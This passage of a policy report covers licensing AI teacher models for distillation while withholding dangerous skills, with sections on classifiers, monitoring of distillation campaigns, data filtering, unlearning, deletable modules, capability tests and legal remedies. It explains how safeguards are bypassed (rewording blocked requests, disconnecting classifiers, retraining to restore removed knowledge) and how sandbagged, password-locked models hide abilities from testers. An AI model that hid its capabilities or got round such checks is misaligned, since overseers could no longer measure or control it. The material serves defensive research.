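The example also assumes that prohibited requests arrive by accident. Someone who wants a restricted answer will reword the request after each block. If every rewording had an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would produce at least one answer about 64% of the time. Blocking each request separately is a poor defence against this, but the logs record the failed attempts. After a run of blocked requests, a licensor should therefore examine everything else from the same user, including the requests that got through.

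### Harmless outputs that add up

Even a classifier that never made a mistake would let through the harmless outputs that can together teach a restricted skill, as the chemistry experiments showed. This is less of a problem in conversation, where a person has to read and combine the answers herself. Nobody is going to study 40,000 harmless explanations of why programs crash, but training software will process all of them.

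The size and make-up of the whole set of outputs therefore matter as much as the content of any one output. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller obtains and on the computing power available for training. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, adds that a distiller can target specific skills by choosing what to ask and how often. A licensed customer could do the same without requesting anything on the excluded list.

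In one example from the campaigns Anthropic uncovered, the prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with "complete and transparent reasoning". A manager might make the same request for ordinary work. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

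Paying customers' use of a teacher model looks much like unauthorized distillation. In July 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters about the company's systems for spotting distillation, which, according to Semafor, look for users who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. A teacher-access customer is paying to generate synthetic data, and may well have the teacher score its student's answers too. The developer would have to switch these alarms off for licensed accounts, because ordinary use would trigger them constantly.

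The developer could instead compare the customer's traffic with the product described in its contract. If the heating firm began sending thousands of questions about how browsers manage memory, something would clearly be wrong, even if each question looked innocent. This works less well for the coding assistant, because its ordinary data overlaps heavily with data that teaches offensive skills. The developer could also cap the number of outputs near the excluded tasks, for example by allowing 5,000 explanations of memory errors rather than 500,000. This should reduce what the student learns, but the developer would have to train trial students on sets of different sizes to find a useful limit. The cap would also have to cover the whole company and its affiliates, because a customer could otherwise spread its requests across several accounts.

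### What monitoring has caught

Unauthorised campaigns show how well traffic monitoring works against people who are trying to hide. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It linked the accounts through signs such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and request metadata. It also detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

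OpenAI found a different kind of campaign, which the Tribune reports began at a low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests that used an extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users. It later traced related activity to a cluster of more than 15,000 users. OpenAI had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July. It attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether a single actor was behind all of it. OpenAI didn't disclose how many of the requests succeeded.

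The July numbers average about four requests per user over two days. No per-account volume limit would have caught that. The developer has to recognise quickly that thousands of accounts are doing the same thing, because it cannot recall outputs it has already sent. In this case, almost four weeks passed between the first activity and the end of the campaign.

Closing the accounts often achieves little. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that the proxy services behind these campaigns replaced banned accounts within hours, and describes companies' own defences as triage. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its distillation traffic with unrelated requests. The article argues for sanctions because distillers otherwise have much to gain and almost nothing to lose. OpenAI now acts against whole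 networks of accounts rather than individual ones, and shares warning signs with other developers. In 2026, it acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, which suggests that its detection is effective but that banned distillers keep coming back.

ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports on a joint advisory issued in September by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. The agencies said Chinese developers had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The American government had made such accusations several times earlier in the year. The agencies urged American companies to detect such activity, alter responses to make them less useful for training, and share information. China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said the United States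 had "extensively distilled Chinese models".

Secretly altering responses is a bad way to enforce a licence, though it may make sense against a fraudulent account. The customer would be paying for corrupted data and might build the errors into a product that other people rely on. Openly refusing the request and logging the reason also withholds the capability, but avoids that risk and lets the customer dispute the decision.

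All of this evidence comes from detected campaigns, so it can't show what share of distillation goes unnoticed. It also comes from companies with a commercial interest in restricting distillation. Still, a licensor has an advantage over a developer facing anonymous distillers, because it knows who the customer is and the customer can't abandon a negotiated contract as easily as a fake account. The licensor's harder task is to tell restricted training from permitted training when the same honest company does both.

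### A teacher in the customer's data centre

These controls depend on who operates the computers. Even a cloud partner's systems may lag behind the developer's. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's next step after the July campaign was to give partner-hosted deployments the same protections as its own tools. A licence for such a deployment should therefore specify which protections the partner must run and how soon it must install new ones.

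The developer loses almost all of these controls if the teacher runs in the customer's own data centre, as Gemini reportedly can for Apple. The developer would never see the engineer's request about the crashing image code. It would have no account to check or traffic to review, and would learn about a suspicious pattern only if the customer reported it. Even if a contract required logs, the customer would keep them.

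The developer could deliver input and output classifiers along with the teacher. These classifiers would help an honest customer avoid mistakes, but a dishonest one could disconnect them or send prompts straight to the model. A customer that can read the teacher's activations or weights can also bypass the classifiers by training on those. Refusal training comes with the weights, but a customer allowed to fine-tune the teacher could weaken the refusals, perhaps without meaning to.

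The developer could regain some control by encrypting the weights and supplying sealed machines that decrypt them only while approved classifiers are running. The customer could keep its data on its own premises, but would otherwise get little more than it could through an API. It would lose access to the teacher's internals, which may be why it wanted the teacher in its own data centre. If the developer hands over usable weights, it can't rely on blocking outputs, so any capability it wants to withhold must be absent from the teacher before delivery.

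## Removing the capability from the teacher

A teacher that refuses to discuss a subject still has whatever it learned about that subject in training, and a customer with access to its weights or activations may be able to use that knowledge. If the teacher never acquired the ability, a jailbreak or a short retraining run cannot recover it, and the customer would have to supply the missing knowledge itself.

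A developer can keep the relevant text out of the training data, try to remove the knowledge after training, or confine the knowledge to certain parameters during training and delete them later.

### Filtering the training data

Data filtering removes text on chosen subjects from the training data so that the model never learns about them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this in biology. It compared several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens of either filtered or unfiltered text.

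The filter had two stages. First, a simple program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. About 91% of documents contained few enough of these terms to go straight into the training set. A small classifier then checked whether each of the rest was really about dangerous biology. Because the classifier ran on so few documents, it added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

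The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Models can often guess the right option in a multiple-choice test, so one version scored each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They still did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

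The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the models on the kind of papers the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Even retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles undid one of those later safeguards, but it didn't raise the filtered models' biology scores.

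This result is reassuring for a customer such as a bank, but less so for a vaccine company, because the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more, and suggest that the real obstacle is getting good training text. Creating the WMDP questions and data cost more than $200,000. But a vaccine company already employs virologists and has many papers, so it could teach the model much of what the filter removed, perhaps without intending harm.

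Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous text, prevented this. But no defence they tested held up when the model was both retrained and given the abstract. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of AI safety research, also warns that online search can give a model abilities that its training left out.

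O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the paper herself, so the model might add little. This is persuasive when the paper states the answer, but less so when the person needs to work out how the paper applies to an experiment that has just failed.

Discarding whole documents is also wasteful, because a long article on cell biology may contain only one dangerous paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was only about 1/30.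 The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology. This is encouraging for a licensor, since many pairs of subjects it might want to separate overlap about as much as medicine and biology do.

The harder practical problem is labelling the text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* can catch 98% of the hazardous documents, but at that setting only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A developer can reduce wrong flags only by letting more hazardous text through.

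Developers say little about how they filter for dangerous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several had mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from the language model's training text, but leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

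### Why unlearned knowledge returns

A developer that already has a trained teacher would have to repeat an enormously expensive training run to filter its data. Unlearning, which alters a trained model to remove knowledge it already has, is much cheaper. One simple method trains the model to lower

L = L_retain − L_forget

where L_retain is the model's prediction error on text it should still handle and L_forget is its error on the unwanted subject. The minus sign makes training increase the second error. However, a model can make worse predictions about virology without losing the internal features that made good ones possible. A little retraining then reconnects them to the output.

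*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model trained to stop displaying a capability can still relearn it quickly. The researchers trained one model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's token probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they then trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one recovered the language much faster than the other learned it.

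A third model began with random parameters and learned from the same English-only teacher. It was about as slow to learn Korean as the teacher was. The two students gave nearly the same outputs, but only one had known Korean before learning from the teacher. The researchers got the same pattern with arithmetic, where they aimed to keep addition and subtraction and remove multiplication and division.

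Like the bilingual student, most customers' students start from a model that already has a lot of knowledge. The experiment suggests that even training such a student to imitate a teacher that lacks that knowledge would only hide the student's knowledge.

Lee and colleagues then replaced the English-only teacher with one that had known both languages and unlearned Korean. Students trained from scratch on its token probabilities were much harder to retrain in Korean than the teacher was, and in some cases nearly as hard as a model that had never seen the language. The teacher had kept a hidden ability in Korean that its students didn't pick up. An unlearned teacher might be acceptable for a customer that receives only outputs or probabilities and trains a student from scratch. It would be a poor choice for a customer that receives the weights and can retrain the teacher directly.

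A licensor could also carry out this step itself, by unlearning the subject in its best model, distilling the result into a fresh one, and licensing the fresh model as the teacher. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting again:

θ_new = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. Distillation from the unlearned model then repairs the damage. At its strongest setting, the method resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80% as much computing as training that model, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the data.

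They also tested the method on Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google, using the WMDP questions for biology and cybersecurity. They shrank every parameter by a quarter and added no noise. The method made unlearning more durable in both subjects but lowered the model's score on a broad test of knowledge by almost 5%. They attribute the drop to the short repair stage, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. They may well be right, but nobody has shown that a longer repair would fully restore a frontier model.

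### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

The third approach lets the model learn the dangerous subject but controls which parameters store that knowledge. In Shilov and colleagues' version, selective gradient masking, the developer reserves a small share of the model's neurons and attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another) for the restricted subject. When the model trains on text labelled as biology, only the reserved parameters can change. When it trains on text labelled as general, it runs without the reserved parameters and changes only the rest. When it trains on unlabelled text, it can use and change all of them. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

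They used this to remove biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, which made training on general knowledge about 6% slower. To restore the knowledge, they had to retrain the model on 92 million tokens of biology, compared with 13 million for a model treated with a leading unlearning method. A model trained on strictly filtered data also needed 92 million, so masking was no more durable than filtering. But masking removed as much biology with less damage to other subjects, partly because it was less affected by mislabelled text. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text tends to change them more than the rest of the model.

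Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects that a developer can switch on and off separately. The company AE Studio developed the method, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), with Anthropic and published it in July 2026.

A language model consists of many layers, and each layer contains a block of neurons. GRAM keeps this block as part of a shared core and adds a smaller block, called a module, for each restricted subject. If h is the input to the block, its output becomes

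output = core(h) + m₁ · module₁(h) + m₂ · module₂(h) + …

where each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. The training software chooses which parts to use and which to change according to the label on the text:

| Text | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core, sometimes with one random module | All the parts that made the prediction |
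| Virology | The core and the virology module | The module every time, and the core with probability p |

The other restricted subjects follow the same rule as virology. In its simplest form, the update after a batch of virology text is

module ← module − η · g_module

core ← core − b · η · g_core

where g is the gradient (the direction in which a change would increase the error), η is the size of the step, and b is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Using a random module now and then on general text teaches the model to work whether its modules are on or off.

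Suppose a model consists of two numbers, a core c = 1 and a virology module v = 0, and its prediction is their sum. The correct prediction for virology text is 2, so the error is 1. With a step size of 0.1, the first update raises v to 0.1. It also raises c to 1.1 if the core is allowed to learn; otherwise c stays at 1. Training continues until the sum reaches 2, and then the developer deletes v.

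| Chance that the core learns (p) | Final c | Final v | Prediction after deleting v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | about 1.33 | about 0.67 | about 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the core as frozen while the model learns from virology text, but Roland and colleagues set p to 0.5 in their main experiment on realistic data. If the core never learns from virology, deleting the module returns the model to where it started. At p = 0.5, about a third of what the model learned remains in the core. The same trade-off applies to a real core, but these fractions don't, because a real core also learns from vast amounts of general text.

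The results were measured with a compute ratio, which compares a model with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data. The ratio is the share of the baseline's training that the baseline needed to predict the same text equally well. A score of 1 means the model matches the fully trained baseline, and 0.5 means it matches the baseline halfway through training. The first test used two million children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules.

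| Method | General topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering, while retraining almost completely reversed the unlearning. A removed topic can still score 0.77 because a model never trained on stories about aliens can predict most of the words in one. In the story experiments, strict separation lowered the score for the topics kept. Raising p from 0 to 1 increased that score from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also increased the score for removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89.

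The second test used realistic data and models with 800 million parameters. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. The data included about 40 million tokens on each subject and 16 billion tokens of general text. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering, both in the capabilities it kept and in those it removed, and the removed capabilities were much harder to restore by retraining than they were after unlearning.

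The four modules give 2⁴ = 16 possible configurations from one training run, whereas filtering would take 16 runs. The researchers closely measured five configurations: the core alone and the core with each module in turn. They also switched on all four modules together, a combination never used in training, and the model handled virology as well as it did with the virology module alone.

The third test covered seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and larger GRAM models fell further behind the baseline on the removed subjects. The results for the two largest sizes each come from a single training run. Roland and colleagues note that larger GRAM models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, but ordinary models improved even more with size.

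When the researchers deleted half the labels, GRAM did better than filtering, which had to treat the unlabelled text as general. The score for removed subjects was lower with GRAM (0.60) than with filtering (0.85). This advantage matters because no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly. But the researchers deleted labels at random, whereas a real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as dangerous work described in unusual terms.

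The retraining test was also light, using about half a million tokens per subject. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used hundreds of times more text. Roland and colleagues say a more determined attacker should expect to recover part of the ability, even from a filtered model.

### Two teachers from one training run

A developer could use GRAM to license different teachers to different customers. It could train one large model with a virology module, then delete the module from the copy for a phone maker, which has no use for virology, and leave it in the copy for a vetted laboratory. Both customers would get the same general ability, and the developer would pay for only one training run. Anthropic gives a similar example of a virology version for a vetted biosecurity laboratory, but as a way to deploy a model rather than to license a teacher.

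If the phone maker receives the weights, the developer has to delete the module from the file, because the customer could turn a disabled module back on. The laboratory's copy also needs good protection against theft. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module had only 49 million parameters, so a thief could copy a module more easily than the whole model. The stolen module should also work in any copy of the general teacher, since they all share the same core.

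Such a licensor may not need GRAM. Roland and colleagues also tried training a model on filtered data and then adding each restricted subject with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged. This performed about as well as GRAM in the main tests. It did worse when labels were missing and when several subjects were switched on together, though the second problem might not matter to a developer with one laboratory customer. The developer would also know that its general teacher had never been trained on text labelled as virology.

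If the laboratory uses the teacher only on the developer's servers, there may be an even simpler option. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users of a filtered model access to a database of dual-use material, which the model can read as needed. The developer could withdraw the database at any time, but a student trained on the resulting answers would keep what it had learned.

Anthropic had not applied GRAM to any of its production models when it published the work, and was not sure it ever would. Several problems would have to be solved first. The experiments measured how well models predict text, which is a rough guide to whether they can carry out a task. The models also had none of the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. If a developer then used reinforcement learning to make the model better at biology, some of the skill might end up in the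 core, where deleting the module would not remove it.

No published experiment appears to have trained students on a GRAM teacher. The nearest evidence is from Lee and colleagues, who trained students on filtered and unlearned teachers. Those students were slow to learn the missing skill, but they were tiny, began with random parameters, and lacked only Korean or multiplication.

A developer could run a more relevant test with a base model of the kind its customers use. It would train one student on permitted outputs from the full teacher and another on answers to the same prompts from the teacher without its virology module, then compare the students on restricted tasks. A text filter can miss skills that pass through harmless answers, so the difference would show how much protection removal adds to a filter. If the two students did equally well, removing the module would have weakened the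 teacher without adding protection.

### Working out what is missing

The main objection to all these methods is that a capable model may be able to reconstruct the missing knowledge from what remains. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from training text that was almost entirely English, because a few documents contained French phrases. This shows how much a model can learn from the little that a filter misses. Reasoning its way to a missing fact is a slightly different problem, but in both cases the model ends up with knowledge the licensor tried to remove. The chemistry experiments with harmless outputs support the objection more directly, because the students improved at a forbidden task by training on neighbouring subjects.

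Filtered models fell further behind ordinary ones as models grew, but that gap is relative, and safety depends on what the model can actually do. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with a million times the compute of Rathi and Radford's largest model, and filtering still divides its effective training compute on medicine by 7,000. The teacher would predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 140 times the compute of Rathi and Radford's largest. The trend suggests that filtering would cut effective compute by a factor of more than 7,000 at that scale, so the real multiple would probably be below 140. Still, a model can know a good deal of medicine even after filtering divides its effective compute on the subject by thousands.

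The objection is more serious for some kinds of knowledge than for others. A model can't deduce arbitrary details by reasoning, but it could plausibly work out a general procedure, especially if it can search the internet or ask a user to try something and report back. None of the filtered models in these studies could reason at length or use tools as current frontier models do. The experiments therefore don't refute the objection for the teachers that customers would most want to license, though it remains unproven in biology. Before relying on the gap in the filtered teacher's knowledge, a developer should test the model with search switched on and no limit on its reasoning.

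### Separating cyber skill from coding

These experiments covered cybersecurity, but they provide only weak evidence that cyber skill can be removed. GRAM's cybersecurity module was trained on research papers about security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, while its core was trained on 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting the papers, but the researchers didn't test whether it also got worse at finding flaws in programs. Lee and colleagues used multiple-choice cyber questions, which test knowledge about hacking more than the ability to do it.

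The Lisp module is more interesting because it contained actual code. It shows that a developer can remove much of a model's ability to predict one uncommon language while leaving its other coding ability largely intact. But Lisp has distinctive notation, whereas exploit code is written in the same languages as other software.

O'Brien and colleagues help explain the difference with their hypothesis that filtering works for precise knowledge from a small subset of documents but fails for general tendencies, such as rudeness, that a model can pick up almost anywhere. Although finding software flaws isn't a tendency, a model learns much of it from the millions of ordinary programs and bug reports that also make it useful for coding. Anthropic acknowledges, as do Roland and colleagues, that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

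A developer may still be able to remove part of the skill. It could filter malicious programs and detailed accounts of how people broke into particular systems out of the training data. It also has complete control over reinforcement learning, so it could license a version of the teacher from before any such training on offensive tasks. The resulting model might be able to find an ordinary bug but struggle to turn it into an attack on a hardened browser. Nobody has published a test of this on a strong coding model. The right test would be a simulated attack rather than questions about security.

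Until someone runs that test, a developer has no good grounds for telling a customer or a regulator that it has removed offensive cyber skill from a teacher that still writes excellent code. If that skill exceeds the level the developer is willing to release, the developer should keep the teacher on its own servers or hand over a weaker one.

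## Checking the student and acting on a breach

Exclusions, filters and a weakened teacher limit what a student is likely to learn, but a developer can't know how well they worked until the student has been trained. The developer then needs a way to check the student, and a way to act if the customer has broken the licence.

### Inspecting the training data

If the developer runs the teacher on its own servers, it can keep a copy of every output and search the copies without asking anyone. It can't see training data the customer added from elsewhere, such as a second teacher's outputs or a collection of malware. The customer has to open its files before anyone can search that data, and those files may contain private material like the heating firm's emails. An auditor can run the search on the customer's premises and report only the matches.

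The developer's records also help it correct its own mistakes. In the earlier example with 10 million requests, the classifier let 50 prohibited outputs through. If a later review finds them, the developer can tell the customer which examples to remove. But deleting an example doesn't undo what the student learned from it. The customer would have to retrain from a copy of the student saved before it was trained on any of the 50, or show that they made no difference to its abilities.

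A dishonest customer could show the auditor one file and train on another. The auditor could check for this by rerunning a short stretch of the training from a saved copy of the student and seeing whether the result matches the next saved copy. This takes computing power, and the auditor would miss anything outside the stretches it reran. Even with a complete and accurate file, the auditor couldn't be sure what the student can do, since the students in the chemistry experiments got better at weapons tasks by training on harmless data.

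### A before-and-after test

Suppose the coding assistant's licence keeps the earlier limit of 30% and margin of 10 percentage points over the base model, but tests the student on 500 offensive tasks. The student fails only if it exceeds both. The base model solves 100 tasks, or 20%, whichever method the testers use. They try three ways of drawing out the student's ability, a process called elicitation. The numbers are invented:

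| Elicitation method | Tasks solved | Rate | Gain over base | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 90 | 18% | −2 points | Pass |
| Instructions with five solved examples | 140 | 28% | 8 points | Pass |
| Brief retraining on similar tasks | 165 | 33% | 13 points | Fail |

All three rows describe the same student. Testers who used only plain instructions would have concluded that distillation had slightly weakened it. The licence should therefore list the methods testers must try, and it should count the best result. Testers should put the same effort into the base model, because otherwise part of the measured gain would come from their extra work on the student.

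Chance affects both scores. The standard error of the 13-point gain is about

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 500 + 0.33 × 0.67 / 500) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 points. A student whose true gain was exactly 10 points would show a gain of 13 or more about one time in seven. Comparing the two models task by task usually reduces this error, because both will find some tasks easy and others hard. A result this close to the margin still justifies a second test with fresh tasks before anyone has to delete a product.

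Weak elicitation can miss just as much capability in real models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports tests on password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password. One of them scored 15.6% after the researchers added random noise to its parameters, 39.2% on average after light fine-tuning, and 57.8% when the prompt included five examples. The fine-tuning scores had a spread of about 12 points either side of the average over five runs. A second model, whose ability the researchers had suppressed with circuit breaking, scored only 26.8% with five examples but 60.8% when they wrote the beginning of the answer for it. A tester who relied on examples alone would have badly underestimated the second model, even though that method worked well on the first.

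Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, got more consistent results by changing a model's internal activations. They set one component to roughly the value it has when the model answers honestly. In eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94 to 101% of the gap between the locked and honest scores, about as much as fine-tuning did. They could find the right component with grade-school science questions and use it to bring out hidden hazardous knowledge, so testers may be able to unlock a student without handling dangerous material. However, the right component depended on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had made the model underperform, and a tester may not know which method a customer used.

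A test can also underestimate a student's abilities when nobody is cheating. Training on another model's style of reasoning may disrupt the student's own reasoning and lower its score until a little more training restores it. A customer that keeps training the student after the test could bring back an ability the testers never saw, so the model clause calls for a new test after each retraining.

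### Hosted and customer-held students

If the student runs on the developer's platform, the developer can test it as soon as training ends and choose which version to test. The developer can also monitor use and switch the student off within minutes. The customer never has the weights, so it can't publish them, although it could still collect the student's answers and train another model on them elsewhere. When another company runs the platform, as Amazon does with Bedrock, the developer needs that company's agreement to do any of this.

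Switching off a student also stops every product built on it. A hospital that uses the student to check its software for flaws would lose that tool even if it had done nothing wrong. The licence can provide for a smaller step first, such as blocking requests for help with cyberattacks while the customer retrains the student.

If the student runs on the customer's own machines, the developer depends on its right to an audit. The licence should specify how much notice the developer must give, what the auditors may open and who pays. Auditors need the weights because they can't retrain the model or change its activations just by sending it questions. They can check that they have the right model by comparing the hash of its file (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) with the hash of the file in the customer's product.

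Few customers will want a supplier's engineers examining their files, especially if the supplier is also a competitor. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, described how a neutral auditor could work inside an AI company's facilities under a non-disclosure agreement. She was discussing how frontier developers could disclose sensitive information, but the same arrangement would suit a teacher licence.

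An auditor can confirm that the student is running on the approved servers, but can't prove that no other copy exists. If the student is already on millions of phones, the customer can replace it with an update, but phones that never install the update will keep the old version.

### Recognising a student from its outputs

An audit covers only the models the customer discloses. The customer might train another in secret, or someone else might train one on outputs the customer resold. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to recognise a student from the text it generates.

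One method depends on watermarking. A language model often has several equally good options for the next word, and it normally picks one at random. A watermarking system instead makes the choice using a secret key and the preceding few words, which leaves a pattern that only someone with the key can detect. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced such a watermark in August, to comply with the EU's AI Act. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that a model trained on watermarked text picks up traces of the pattern. Testers who had the texts the model might have trained on could detect these traces even when only 1% of its training data was watermarked. A model that hadn't trained on watermarked text would have had less than a one in 100,000 chance of showing so strong a signal.

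Without those texts, detection is much harder. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a test for a suspect model that they can only question. They collect the suspect's answers to 1,900 maths problems, then have the teacher write answers under its real key and under 999 decoy keys. For each collection, they calculate how a small third model would have to change its parameters to become more likely to write that text. After removing the changes that all such texts have in common, they measure how closely the suspect's answers match the teacher's under each key:

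p = (1 + number of decoy keys that match at least as well as the real key) / 1,000

If the real key matches best, p is 0.001, so an innocent model would get this result only once in 1,000 tests.

At that false positive rate, the test caught 79% of 1,200 distilled models when each word choice depended on one preceding token, and 45% when it depended on three. The best earlier method caught 29% and 1.3% in the same two cases. A developer who used the better test on 2,000 public models, 20 of them distilled, would expect to catch between 9 and 16 of the distilled models and wrongly flag two others.

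The students in these experiments had trained on mathematics, and the test worked only on prompts close to that subject. At a 1% false positive rate and using three preceding tokens, it detected 83% of students when the prompts were the same kind of maths problem, but 4% when they were requests for code and 1% when they were ordinary chat. It did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training data carried the watermark. Reinforcement learning left the signal intact, but further fine-tuning on ordinary reasoning text nearly erased it from the student's answers. A test of the student's probabilities on its original training data still detected the signal, which is another reason for an audit right to include the weights.

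The developer already knows that a licensed customer trained on the teacher, so it needs to find out whether the student trained on restricted outputs. It could watermark outputs near the excluded subject with a separate key, then check the student for that watermark. But restricted outputs would usually make up far less than 10% of the data, and Anthropic notes that code carries little watermark because it allows few alternative word choices. Anthropic's watermark also doesn't identify the customer. Watermarks therefore seem more useful for detecting students trained without a license than for proving that a customer trained on a forbidden exploit.

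Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, use the developer's logs instead. They fine-tuned 50 copies of a small model on the teacher's written reasoning and 50 on reference answers from another source. They measured how well each copy predicted the teacher's reasoning on 500 questions, and checked which group a suspect resembled. The test correctly classified every suspect, distilled or independent, but with 50 copies in each group it can't establish a false positive rate below about 2%. In the search of 2,000 public models, that rate would mean about 40 false accusations.

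The method assumes that the logged questions were in the suspect's training data and that the auditor used the same training procedure as the suspect's owner. An investigator would struggle to establish either for an unlicensed suspect, but a licence could require the customer to disclose both. The developer could then train one group of copies with the restricted outputs and another without them. Comparing the student with both groups might show that it had used the restricted set as a whole, but would be weak grounds for accusing a customer over a single output. On individual examples, Chen and Du's test ranked a distilled model above an independent one only about two times in three. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) did better on a related task, ranking a question from the training data above an unused one about 85% of the time, but it still got about one pair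 in seven wrong.

### Legal claims against the customer

If the test and the training files both show that a customer broke the exclusion, the developer has several possible claims under American law. Variant analysed these claims for Anthropic's case. It has a financial stake in its conclusions, but court rulings and other legal writers support most of its main points.

Breach of contract is the most direct claim, but the developer has to show a loss. Variant explains that in *X v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California accepted that X's terms bound a company that had scraped posts from its site, but dismissed the contract claim. The only damage X had properly alleged came from the copying and sale of the data, which the court left to copyright law. A developer whose customer trained on exploits may have lost no sales. The licence can set damages in advance, although a court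 may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment. It can also require the customer to delete the student.

A developer can't rely on copyright in the outputs. Tiwari, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, cites *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), in which an appeals court held that copyright requires a human author. In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Copyright law can still defeat the contract claim through pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides state-law claims that interfere with it. In *Bright Data*, the court objected that X was using its standard terms to control the copying of users' posts as an owner could, though it didn't own them. AI developers' standard terms have a similar weakness, since they give outputs to the customer and then restrict how the customer may use them.

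Courts don't always accept this argument. Reddit sued Anthropic for collecting its users' posts to train Claude, and Anthropic replied that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. National Law Review's *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (2026) reports that a judge largely rejected that defence in September, because the contract claim and two others each required something more than unauthorised copying. The case is still pending. Law professor Guy Rub's review of four decades of rulings, which Variant cites, also found that copyright law usually doesn't override contract claims. A developer enforcing a paid licence probably has the stronger argument, though Anthropic would have to explain why it once argued the opposite.

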